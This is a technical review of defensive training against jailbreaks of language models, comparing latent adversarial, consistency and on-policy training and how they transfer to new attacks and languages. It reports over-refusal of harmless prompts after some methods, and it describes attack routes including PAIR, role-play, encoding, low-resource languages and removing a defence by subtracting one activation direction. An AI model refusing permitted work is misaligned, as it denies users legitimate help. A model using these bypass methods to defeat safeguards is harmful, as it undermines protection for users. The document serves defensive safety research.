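Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when its push towards refusal is at least 2, and that a harmful prompt produces a push of 3. If a δ within the limit ε can subtract 1.5, the push falls to 1.5 and the model answers. Training then has to raise the original push on that prompt to at least 3.5 for the model to keep refusing. An easy way to do that is to raise the push on every prompt, including harmless ones, which is why the fourth step matters.

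The search for a perturbation δ doesn't require a prompt that would produce it, and there may not be one. This makes the training broad, because a single δ can represent many prompts nobody has thought of, but it can also waste effort on perturbations no user could cause. If a jailbreak shifts the activations by more than the limit ε, the training gives no particular reason to expect a refusal.

In Coalson and Hong's comparison, which included adaptive attacks, latent adversarial training stopped almost as many attacks as their own method but made the model refuse more harmless prompts. There is therefore stronger evidence that latent adversarial training resists adaptive attacks than that circuit breakers do, though circuit breakers also looked strong until other people attacked them.

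### Training a model to be consistent

Many jailbreaks work on models that would refuse the same request if asked plainly. Consistency training uses the model's behaviour on the plain request as the training target for the disguised version, so the developer needs pairs of prompts but doesn't have to write any refusals.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the output. Researchers first developed it to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. To apply it to jailbreaks, a developer gives the original model the plain request, saves its reply, and trains the model to give that reply to the disguised request:

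BCT loss = −log P(saved reply to the plain request | disguised request)

BCT uses the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss with a different source of replies. A BCT adapter is therefore very similar to the adapters that Mou and colleagues trained on SafeEdit, except that the refusals come from the model itself instead of GPT-4.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the activations instead. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced it after an experiment on sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B. While the model read a question that contained the user's opinion, they overwrote its activations with those from the same question without the opinion. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%. ACT trains the model to produce those activations without outside help:

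ACT loss = average over layers and shared tokens of |activation on disguised request − original activation on plain request|²

The shared tokens are the identical ones at the end of both prompts. If the disguise rewords the whole request, the prompts share only the few formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at every position, but the model's behaviour became unstable.

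ACT therefore changes the model's state just before it starts to reply, and the loss doesn't include the reply. The disguise remains available to the model, which can still attend to the earlier tokens while it writes. ACT gives the adapter a more definite goal than circuit breakers do, because it pulls activations towards a state from which the model normally refuses instead of only pushing them away from a harmful direction.

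Both consistency methods depend on the model's refusals of plain requests. If it answers a plain harmful request, consistency training will teach it to answer the disguised version too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only requests that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised.

### BCT ahead on ordinary chat models

Irpan and colleagues built their training pairs from HarmBench requests and several kinds of jailbreak, including role play, text added before or after the request, and harmful requests hidden among harmless ones. Filtering left between 830 and 1,330 examples for each model. They trained only the attention weights to save memory. They don't describe using low-rank adapters, so their results apply to adapters only indirectly.

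They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's written reasoning turned off. These are the results for the three largest models. The over-refusal column shows how often each model refused harmless WildJailbreak prompts written to resemble jailbreaks.

| Model | Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 1.9% |
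| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 71.3% | 44.4% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | BCT | 3.5% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | ACT | 13.5% | 24.6% | 4.8% |

BCT stopped more attacks than ACT on all five models and both tests, usually by a wide margin. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT, averaged over the two tests. But BCT also made Gemini refuse more than a quarter of the harmless look-alikes, while ACT had little effect on how often it refused them. Irpan and colleagues suggest that ACT may teach the model to recognise fewer harmful prompts than BCT does, but also to mistake fewer harmless prompts for harmful ones. There were only 105 look-alikes,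 so small differences in the last column mean little.

The test attacks included both jailbreaks used in training and new ones, and the paper doesn't report separate results for them, so a retained effect can't be calculated. A BCT model could have blocked nearly all the familiar attacks and far fewer of the new ones.

Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, treating the model's reply to the plain request as the better answer and its reply to the disguised request as the worse one. On Gemini this worked about as well as BCT against attacks, but the model refused 36.2% of the harmless look-alikes. The same loss did poorly in Mou and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their unsafe replies came from another company's model. Irpan and colleagues' result fits that explanation, since both replies came from the model being trained, but the two studies differ in many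 other ways.

Supervised training on a model's own replies did not always protect better against attacks than training on an older model's replies. Attacks on ClearHarm succeeded 3.9% of the time against Gemma 3 4B trained on replies from the older Gemma 2, compared with 33.7% after BCT, which uses the model's own replies. But the version trained on Gemma 2's replies refused more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones (18.1% against 7.6%) and scored 1.6 points lower on MMLU.

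Combining the two consistency methods on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone, but the methods seem to change the model differently. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers to the two prompts more alike but moved the activations for those prompts further apart.

### ACT ahead on reasoning models

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) repeated the comparison on five reasoning models and got the opposite ranking. They trained low-rank adapters, mostly of rank 64 and on the attention layers' query and value matrices, with about 100 pairs for each model. The disguised requests came from PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. ACT matched activations on the roughly six tokens shared at the end of each pair. Both methods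 also trained on 100 harmless instructions, with a loss that kept the model's behaviour on them unchanged.

The static test used new HarmBench requests, each with one PAIR-style disguise. For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker against every version of every model and gave it 40 attempts per request, counting any success as a break.

| Model | Static: none | Static: BCT | Static: ACT | Adaptive: none | Adaptive: BCT | Adaptive: ACT |
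|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 51.0% | 2.4% | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 88% | 57% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 97% | 15.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% | 1% |

Under the adaptive attack, ACT did better than BCT on four models and tied on GPT-OSS-20B. In the static test, ACT was clearly ahead only on the two Qwen models. BCT reduced attack success to zero on two other models where ACT didn't, although the paper describes ACT's remaining attack success as uniformly lower. With about 98 requests per test, those two gaps and the one on Gemma could be chance.

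These are the retained effects when the static attacks are treated as familiar and the adaptive ones as novel. GPT-OSS-20B is left out because so few static attacks worked on it to begin with.

| Model | Retained effect, BCT | Retained effect, ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.84 | 1.03 |

On Qwen3-8B, BCT cut both kinds of attack by about 70%, so it kept as large a share of its effect against the adaptive attacks as ACT did, but it was weaker against both kinds. On Gemma, the two methods were about equal against the static attacks, but ACT kept much more of its effect against the adaptive ones. The ratio of 3.3 for Qwen3-1.7B is high because BCT hardly helped against the static attacks on that model, which makes the denominator very small, so it doesn't show that BCT is very durable.

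That row also shows a weakness in the adaptive test. After BCT, the adaptive attacker broke 36% of requests on Qwen3-1.7B in 40 attempts each, while a fixed list with one prompt per request broke 51%. A competent attacker would have tried the fixed list too, so the adaptive figures are lower bounds on what such an attacker could achieve, and perhaps loose ones.

The attacker practised on only 15 requests, and Shah and colleagues report those separately from the other 85. Against Phi-4 with BCT, it succeeded on 67% of the practice requests but 6% of the others, apparently because its attacks were specific to particular requests and didn't transfer. An attacker that practised on every request might have succeeded on far more than 15.3% overall. ACT looks better here, since the attacker succeeded on none of the practice requests for four of the five models, but zero out of 15 is still compatible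 with a true success rate of 20%.

The adaptive attack in this test was only partly new, because the attacker started from PAIR examples and PAIR also supplied the training pairs. The results are good evidence that ACT withstands an optimised version of a familiar attack, but they don't show how it handles encoded text, other languages or long conversations.

In the same paper, Shah and colleagues also trained the same five models to resist prompt injection. An attacker based on a smaller model, with eight attempts instead of 40, still succeeded against ACT 59.3% of the time on Qwen3-8B and at least 96% of the time on Gemma. Injection may be harder to stop because the model has no ready-made refusal to fall back on. Even so, a near-zero success rate for one adaptive attack doesn't guarantee a similar rate for another.

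The paper doesn't report over-refusal for the jailbreak-trained models. It gives MMLU scores, which fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points with ACT and by 0.4 to 2.4 points with BCT. Irpan and colleagues found little over-refusal after ACT, but their ACT models also stopped far fewer attacks.

### Why the two papers disagree

BCT's lead in the earlier paper was more than 30 percentage points on Gemini, though Shah and colleagues describe it as modest. The reversal therefore needs explaining.

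Shah and colleagues think the difference between ACT and BCT comes mainly from how they treat reasoning. When BCT trains a reasoning model, the saved reply includes hundreds or thousands of tokens of written reasoning, and the model may learn to refuse only after similar reasoning. ACT trains the activations that come before the reasoning. To test this explanation, they gave the trained models reasoning that already favoured a harmful answer. The ACT versions of all five models still refused at least 98% of the time, while the BCT versions of most of them complied. In a variant where Qwen3-8B could continue the reasoning, the ACT version continued to favour the harmful answer for an average of 342 tokens, then changed course and refused 95% of the time. Its refusals therefore didn't depend on a safe opening, unlike those of a model with shallow alignment.

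The experiment supports their explanation, but other differences between the papers could matter as much:

- **Training data.** Irpan and colleagues used around a thousand examples covering several kinds of jailbreak. Shah and colleagues used about 100 of one kind. BCT has to learn a whole reply from each example, so it may need more of them.
- **Tuning.** Shah and colleagues adjusted ACT's rank, scale and choice of matrices for each model, looking for the largest change that didn't destabilise it. BCT got one recipe for all five. In the earlier paper, every method got a search over learning rates.
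- **Choice of version.** Irpan and colleagues picked versions that balanced safety against over-refusal. Shah and colleagues picked the version with the lowest loss on ten held-out requests, which put no weight on over-refusal.

The last two suggest that the papers may have tested ACT at different strengths, weakly in the earlier one, where it did little harm, and strongly in the later one, where it lowered MMLU scores by several points. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because none of the ACT settings that Irpan and colleagues tried on Gemini came close to BCT's effect on attacks. An experiment that trained one model with reasoning on and off, using the same pairs and equal tuning, would settle more than either paper does. For now, ACT looks like the better choice for a reasoning model with few training pairs, and BCT for an ordinary chat model with many.

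### The steering direction

ACT seems to work largely by shifting activations along one direction. Shah and colleagues calculated it at each layer by averaging the difference between the ACT model and the original at the shared tokens:

d = average of (ACT activation − original activation), scaled to length 1

They then added multiples of d to the original Qwen3-8B to see whether this alone would make it refuse, and subtracted them from the ACT version to see whether it would comply again.

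| Multiple of d | Original + d: jailbreaks refused | ACT − d: jailbreaks refused | Original + d: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.2% | 20.7% |

A single direction, d, therefore reproduces most of the adapter's effect on refusals in this model, at least for these attacks. It resembles the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found by comparing two sets of prompts, but it comes from comparing two models. With d applied at a multiple of 5, the original model refused most jailbreaks and no harmless prompts, so d doesn't simply make the model refuse everything.

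The other models gave messier results. On Qwen3-1.7B, adding a multiple of d large enough to stop nearly every jailbreak also made the model refuse 56.1% of harmless prompts. On Gemma, adding d raised the refusal rate on jailbreaks only from about 7% to 34%, and subtracting it from the ACT version had no effect. On Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B, many of the altered replies were empty or otherwise unusable. ACT may have changed those models in a less linear way, or Shah and colleagues may not have found the right layers and strengths.

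### On-policy consistency training

BCT trains the model on replies saved before training begins, so, like other supervised fine-tuning, it may not teach the model to recover from a reply that starts badly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write new replies throughout training. Shah is also a lead author of this paper.

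The method uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher:

1. The model in training gets the disguised request and writes a reply.
2. The teacher gets the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply.
3. Training makes tokens less likely where the model gave them a higher probability than the teacher did, and more likely where it gave them a lower one.

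For each token, the penalty is

log P(token | disguised request, model in training) − log P(token | plain request, teacher)

Suppose the model starts its reply by agreeing to help, and that it gave this first token a probability of 0.6. The teacher, which is given only the plain harmful request and doesn't have to generate a reply, assigns the same token 0.001. The penalty is log(0.6 ÷ 0.001), or about 6.4, which strongly discourages that opening. If the model had started with an apology, and the probabilities were 0.3 from the model and 0.95 from the teacher, the penalty would be about −1.2, which encourages the apology.

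Han and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on 100 pairs of HarmBench requests and PAIR disguises, then tested them on new requests with nearly the same adaptive attacker that Shah and colleagues used. The paper gives BCT's adaptive results inconsistently, and these figures come from its detailed table:

| Model | Adaptive attack success: none | BCT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
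| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both methods cut the success rate of static attacks from between 32% and 38% to below 5% on all three models. On-policy training kept almost all of its effect under the adaptive attack, with retained effects between 0.99 and 1.03. The retained effect for BCT was 0.82 on Qwen3-4B and 0.99 on Qwen3-8B.

BCT's zero on GPT-OSS-20B isn't useful, because the training badly damaged the model's capabilities. Its score on competition maths fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, and on graduate-level science questions from 62.6% to 3.5%. With the on-policy version, the model scored 88.4% and 57.6%. But the title's claim of "minimal capability degradation" doesn't hold for Qwen3-8B. Training on only 100 pairs cut its maths score from 80.8% to 59.2% and its science score from 57.1% to 37.9%. Qwen3-4B kept its maths and science scores after the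 same amount of training, but its score for following detailed instructions fell from 84.3% to 68.4%.

The comparison with BCT also somewhat favours the on-policy method. For each Qwen3-4B training prompt, BCT trained on the same saved reply five times, while the on-policy method used eight new replies in each of 18 passes, or 144 in all. Some of the on-policy method's advantage may come from the variety of replies rather than from the model writing them during training. Training BCT on many saved teacher replies per prompt would help separate the two effects.

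Han and colleagues did not compare their method with ACT on jailbreaks. On Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the two models that both papers tested, adaptive attacks succeeded about 1% of the time or less against each method, so the published figures give no reason to prefer either on robustness. Han and colleagues required a score of 0.75 to count a reply as a successful attack, while Shah and colleagues used a different judge and required 0.5. Such details can change results considerably. BCT on Qwen3-8B let through 4.1% of static attacks in one paper and 18.4% in the other.

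### Attackers with access to the weights

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the model's weights and use its gradients to guide the search. White-box testing first exposed the weaknesses of circuit breakers, so this is a serious gap. Their steering experiment also suggests a weakness. Subtracting one direction removed nearly all of the ACT defence from both Qwen3 models, and anyone with both the original and the trained weights could calculate that direction. This matters less for a model that people can reach only through a chat interface, but all five models in the study have openly available weights.

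They also say it is unclear how models trained with ACT or BCT behave after further fine-tuning on other tasks. Neither loss prepares the model for such fine-tuning. ACT matches activations under the weights the model has during training, and later fine-tuning could shift those activations even if its data contains no harmful requests.

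## How far the effect carries to unfamiliar attacks and inputs

A refusal adapter usually works best on prompts similar to its training examples. Developers want to know how quickly the effect weakens as prompts become less similar, but different ways of measuring similarity often give conflicting results.

### What makes an attack near or far

Suppose the training set contains a plain harmful request in English, and a user then sends one of these prompts:

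| New prompt | Words shared with the training request | Same harmful aim | Same kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, reworded | Some | Yes | Yes |
| The request inside a role-play story | Most | Yes | No |
| The request in Zulu | Almost none | Yes | Arguable |
| The request in encoded text | None | Yes | No |
| The request spread over ten messages | Few in any one message | Yes | No |
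| A harmless question on a similar subject | Many | No | Not an attack |

The model should refuse the first five and answer the last. If the adapter has mostly learned vocabulary, the model will tend to miss the translated and encoded versions and refuse the harmless question. Sorting attacks into families helps somewhat, but two role-play attacks may share little besides the label, and the boundaries between families are a matter of judgment.

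Measuring embedding distance avoids that decision. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates for a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so the distance between two prompts' embeddings is a rough measure of how much their meanings differ. In *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Paul Wang (2026) tested how refusals change with this distance. Wang selected 47 prompts with many close neighbours from the 80,000 or more in WildJailbreak and used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on subsets chosen in this way. He then tested the models on 2,999 prompts at varied distances from the training examples. He calculated the distances from each model's own embeddings, reduced to fewer dimensions, and used a larger model to judge the replies.

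Wang presented the design at a seminar in May 2026, but no paper with the results seems to have appeared. If refusals declined steadily with distance, a developer could estimate which attacks a patch would cover before anyone tried them. The analysis would have to subtract the original model's refusal rate at each distance, because that model may already have refused distant prompts more or less often than near ones. It would also need harmless prompts at the same distances, since a model that refused everything would show no decline. With ten equal distance bands, each would have about 300 prompts and a sampling error of up to about ±6 percentage points, small enough to detect a large decline. However, even the most distant test prompt would come from the same collection as the training examples.

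Embedding distance also may not predict refusals well. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tests whether a refusal direction calculated from prompts in one language controls refusals in another. Directions from English and Belarusian worked in many languages. Directions from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model's safety training had largely failed, had little effect in any language. The similarity between two languages' directions did not straightforwardly predict whether one would work in the other. The paper compares directions, not individual prompts, but its results suggest that closeness inside the model does not always mean similar behaviour.

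A model can also refuse one prompt and answer a very similar one that differs by a single phrase. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) made templates by replacing the harmful phrases in prompts with gaps, filled each template several times with different terms, and tested the resulting prompts on seven open models. Templates that drew unsafe answers with only some of their fills produced 60–100% of all the unsafe answers. Testing one fill per template would have missed about half of the templates that could draw an unsafe answer.

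### From one example to a whole strategy

Developers often see a new jailbreak succeed a few times and want to block everything like it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works with six jailbreak strategies, including reworded requests, encoded text and gradual conversations. They also altered each strategy to make a variant, for example by changing the encoding, adding a new framing or lengthening the prompt. The training set, the test set and the set of variants each used different harmful requests.

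Their procedure has three steps:

1. Collect one or a few successful examples of each strategy.
2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at various harmful requests.
3. Adapt a defence to the examples and imitations, along with harmless queries from real users.

The strongest defence was a fine-tuned input classifier, a separate model that reads each prompt and decides whether to block it. Peng and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter on Llama Guard 2, Meta's 8-billion-weight classifier. They did not change the models that answered the prompts (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B). After one example of each strategy, average attack success fell by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the variants.

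The retained effect is 0.936 ÷ 0.996, or about 0.94, which is very good. However, 0.4% of the original attack success rate remained on the familiar strategies and 6.4% on the variants, which is 16 times as much. An attacker who can try many variants would care more about that difference than about the retained effect.

The classifier's results don't show how well a refusal adapter would work. A classifier only has to choose between allowing and blocking, while a refusal adapter changes the model that writes the answers. Peng and colleagues could also adjust the classifier's threshold after training to keep the refusal rate unchanged, but an adapter on a chat model has no control that simple.

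Two of the other defences lost more of their effect on the variants. One used regular expressions, which match patterns of characters in the prompt. With one example per strategy, these cut attack success on the familiar strategies more than fifteenfold, but a pattern that matches one encoding or set phrase may not match its replacement. The other was a simple classifier trained on prompt embeddings. It may have lost effect because the embeddings recorded much of a prompt's style and format as well as its meaning. Llama Guard 2 was already trained to recognise harmful requests, so it probably relied less on the form of the examples.

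Training with the full number of imitations cut the rate at which attacks got past the fine-tuned classifier from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over familiar strategies and variants. Using the strongest language model to produce the imitations, instead of the weakest, cut attack success by roughly 40%. Somebody training a refusal adapter on a few observed attacks should probably try adding imitations too, though the benefit might be smaller for a chat model.

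The fine-tuned classifier blocked few additional harmless queries, but this part of the test was easy. The harmless queries used for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have adapted to that collection. Ordinary queries also seldom resemble jailbreaks. The variants were also fixed in advance, so nobody was searching for weaknesses in the trained classifier. The results are from 2024 and used models that developers have long since replaced, but the comparison between the defences is probably still useful.

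### Transfer between kinds of attack

Kim, Park and Choi (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*. They used LoRA to train a Llama model to refuse some categories of prompt within one family of attack, and found that most of the unseen categories were either no safer than before or more vulnerable. Mou and colleagues' first round of patching also gave only weak evidence of transfer.

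A small experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B had a better outcome. The model usually refused plain harmful requests from HarmBench but answered most of them when a fictional framing presented them as research for a novel. The experimenter trained a LoRA adapter with a method called conceptual fusion, which is very similar to ACT:

loss = |activation on framed request − original activation on plain request|² + λ × change in replies to plain requests

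The constant λ sets how strongly training preserves the model's replies to plain requests. Without the term it weights, the model broke down and treated every request as the same programming exercise. With λ at 1/8, refusals of framed requests rose from about 20% to a little under 90%. Refusals also rose considerably under a screenplay framing that was not in the training data. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own refusals was less effective. The version that did least harm raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 58% to 72%, while conceptual fusion did not raise them.

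This is a promising result for a single adapter, but the test with the second framing proves very little. A novel and a screenplay are nearly the same excuse, so the adapter may have learned to recognise requests from writers. The experimenter did not try harmless requests in either framing, so we don't know whether the model now refuses everything a novelist asks. With only 50 test requests, even 45 refusals are compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from 79% to 96%. A program counted refusals by looking for particular words, so it could wrongly count a reply that apologises and then helps.

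With λ at 1/64, the adapter did best on the unseen framing, but the model began to refuse fewer plain requests. A developer who tuned λ on one unseen framing might weaken refusals that already worked. A more convincing test would be to train the adapter on fiction and then test it on encoded text, false authority and other languages, with harmless requests in every format.

### New languages

There is much better evidence on languages. Neuwinger and colleagues trained open chat models on harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages, including English, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. They tested them on translated HarmBench requests, none of which had been used to make the training prompts, in 59 languages other than English. Sixteen of those were not in the training data. Treating the trained languages as familiar and the other 16 as novel gives these retained effects:

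| Model | Attack success, 43 trained languages | Attack success, 16 new languages | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 0.89 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 0.99 |

This is strong evidence of transfer, but the averages include some failures. In Apertus, attack success fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Many of the new languages are close relatives of trained ones, as Bosnian is of Croatian and Serbian, but this can't fully explain the results. Zulu improved little even though it is related to Swahili, which was in the training data, while attack success in Basque, which has no known living relatives, fell from 13.7% to 1.7%. The amount of text the model saw in each language during pretraining may matter more.

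Training a model in a language doesn't guarantee that it will be safe in that language. The success rate of attacks on Olmo in Amharic, one of the trained languages, rose from 5.8% before training to 23.1% after. The original model may have handled Amharic too badly to give many harmful answers, which was also the case for GPT-3.5 Turbo with encoded text.

Llama also refused more harmless prompts in the new languages, where its average refusal rate across languages rose from 4.0% to 6.8%. In the trained languages, the average stayed almost level, at 4.6% before and 4.8% after. The rate in Irish rose from zero to 14.8%. Apertus showed no such increase on average. The human raters in the study agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, so some of these refusals may have been reasonable.

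Training in 43 languages besides English is much broader than a typical patch. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested narrower sets. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals others had already removed, and used DPO to train refusals back in. The test covered 12 European languages, which they divided into six high-resource ones, with plenty of text and tools available, and six low-resource ones.

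| Training data | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training the 70B model only in English left clear gaps in protection, the largest in Slovenian, where attacks still succeeded 19.8% of the time. Training in all twelve languages closed the gaps, but it used twelve times as many examples, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

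Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the twelve-language mixture as the best for both models, but on the 8B model it let through more attacks in low-resource languages than English-only training did. English-only training, however, reduced the share of replies in the language of the question by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in the wrong language is still safe, but it is a poor reply to someone who can't read it.

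Transfer between languages also depends on which language the model was trained in. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model in one language at a time, the English-trained version let through 6.2% of Latvian attacks, fewer than the 8.1% for the Latvian-trained version. The Latvian-trained version let through 35% of English attacks. This fits the finding that refusal directions from well-protected languages work more widely than those from poorly protected ones. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, with its refusals intact, let through 34.6% of the Latvian attacks, so the training did more than restore the missing refusals.

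The underlying model also matters. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tests safety training of selected pathways inside a model, using only high-resource languages. On translated plain harmful requests, attack success was 1.16% for Gemma 2 9B and 5.88% for Qwen3 8B. On another multilingual test, MultiJail, Qwen still gave harmful answers 23.39% of the time. Adding languages with less text available improved both models' results on both tests.

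A developer who can train in only one language should therefore probably choose English, but should add other languages where possible and test each one separately. These papers compare training data but don't compare low-rank updates with full fine-tuning, so it remains unclear how well the effect of a small adapter would carry over.

### Gaps in the evidence

Published tests cover new requests, altered versions of known attacks and new languages reasonably well, but they cover long conversations far less. Neuwinger and colleagues used only single messages. Peng and colleagues included gradual conversations among their six strategies, but their defence was a classifier. Training on internal representations protected well against both single-turn and multi-turn attacks in at least one method's own tests. That is some reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that a patch trained on single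 questions would still work in a twenty-message conversation, and no published study seems to test this directly.

An adapter trained on plain requests may fail in a long conversation, because each message may look harmless and there may be no single one that triggers a refusal. The model's earlier replies are also part of the input, and it may already have helped with several related questions by the time it ought to refuse. Consistency training would also require someone to write a plain version of the whole conversation.

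Tests on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools or acts on a user's behalf, are almost as scarce. The exceptions are the tests of the adapter in *Before Retrieval Begins* and Shah and colleagues' work on prompt injection. An adapter that has learned to make a model begin its replies with an apology may have little effect when the model begins with a command to a tool. To measure this, researchers would have to count harmful actions as well as harmful text.

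Results that combine several kinds of attack in one score, like those of Irpan and colleagues, don't fill these gaps. Encoded text also needs separate results, because a model can refuse a request in every human language tested and still answer it when the request is encoded.

Real attackers can also combine shifts, such as a new language and a jailbreak. Before the extra training, Apertus v1.5 8B gave harmful answers to 1.8% of HarmBench requests that Neuwinger and colleagues had translated and adapted to local cultures. When they put such requests inside jailbreak prompts, the figure was 24.6%. Testing languages and jailbreaks separately would have made the model look much safer.

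No developer seems to have published a before-and-after test of a single fine-tuned patch in which a new group of red-teamers tried to get around it. Companies publish red-teaming results for finished models, but those models have been through many kinds of training and may be protected by classifiers, so the results don't show what any one patch contributed.

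## What later fine-tuning does to refusals

Later training that teaches the model something else, such as mathematics or a friendlier tone, can also make a refusal adapter fail on prompts it once handled well. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call this safety alignment drift, a term that also covers new over-refusals. Their tests confirmed that training on entirely harmless examples can make a chat model less safe.

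### How an unrelated task weakens refusals

The loss used to train a maths adapter does not penalise changes to refusals. If the update alters weights or activations that refusal depends on, refusals change as a side effect.

Later fine-tuning may weaken refusals in a way that shows only under attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when its push towards refusal is at least 2. A plain harmful request produces a push of 5, and the same request inside a jailbreak produces 2.5. If an adapter trained on maths lowers every push by 1, the model still refuses the plain request, at 4, but complies with the jailbreak, at 1.5. A developer who tested only plain requests would see no change in refusals.

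Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, looked for this overlap in the weights of Llama 2 7B. They found the strongest directions of the change that safety training had made, then measured

share = size of the change within those directions ÷ size of the whole change

After further training on maths problems, the share of the total change that lay inside the chosen directions fell in every model they tested, and models with a larger fall tended to lose more safety. They conclude that fine-tuning counteracts the safety update. But the share can also fall because further training adds unrelated changes. If the safety change has size 3 inside the chosen directions and 4 outside, its total size is 5 and the share is 0.6. Adding an unrelated change of size 5, perpendicular to everything else, raises the total to 7.1 and lowers the share to 0.42 without altering the safety change. The correlation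 with lost safety is some evidence for their conclusion, but the falling share alone doesn't show that any of the safety change was undone.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured activations instead. As they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts activated the model's refusal directions less and less, the directions moved, and attacks succeeded more often. This is more direct evidence of interference, but they trained the model on ten harmful examples, which push against refusals much more directly than maths problems do.

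### Training objective and training budget

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, asked whether the choice of loss affects how much safety a model loses. They trained rank-16 adapters on school maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO and three other objectives:

- **Conditional fine-tuning**, which marks the input with a control token for safe or unsafe behaviour.
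- **Inoculation prompting**, which adds an explicit request for some bad behaviour to about half the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request.
- **KL regularisation**, which penalises predictions that differ from the original model's.

They tested the results with five jailbreaks: a demand for a helpful opening, an unrestricted persona, role play, an encyclopaedia-style framing and translation into Zulu.

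When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on maths, the choice of training objective made little difference to its vulnerability to attacks up to about 50,000 tokens. From 200,000 tokens, supervised fine-tuning and DPO made the model steadily more vulnerable, while ORPO and inoculation prompting did much less harm. At 800,000 tokens, the model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5% of the maths problems, and 9.3% of attacks on it succeeded. Attacks on the ORPO model succeeded slightly less often, at 8.7%, but it solved only 60.0% of the problems.

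The paper's averages fit this account badly. Averaged over all training budgets, attacks on the maths-trained Llama succeeded 8.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 10.1% after inoculation prompting and 11.5% with KL regularisation. Averaging could hide a late rise under supervised fine-tuning, but that would not easily explain why the rate was highest with KL regularisation, which Vennemeyer and colleagues credit with limiting the damage. On law and cybersecurity, the six averages were within about one percentage point of each other, a spread smaller than their margins of error.

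The training data differed slightly between objectives. The rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, so both methods gave the model some safety training along with the maths. ORPO's low attack success rate may come partly from those examples, but they probably aren't the whole explanation, because DPO used them too and still did poorly.

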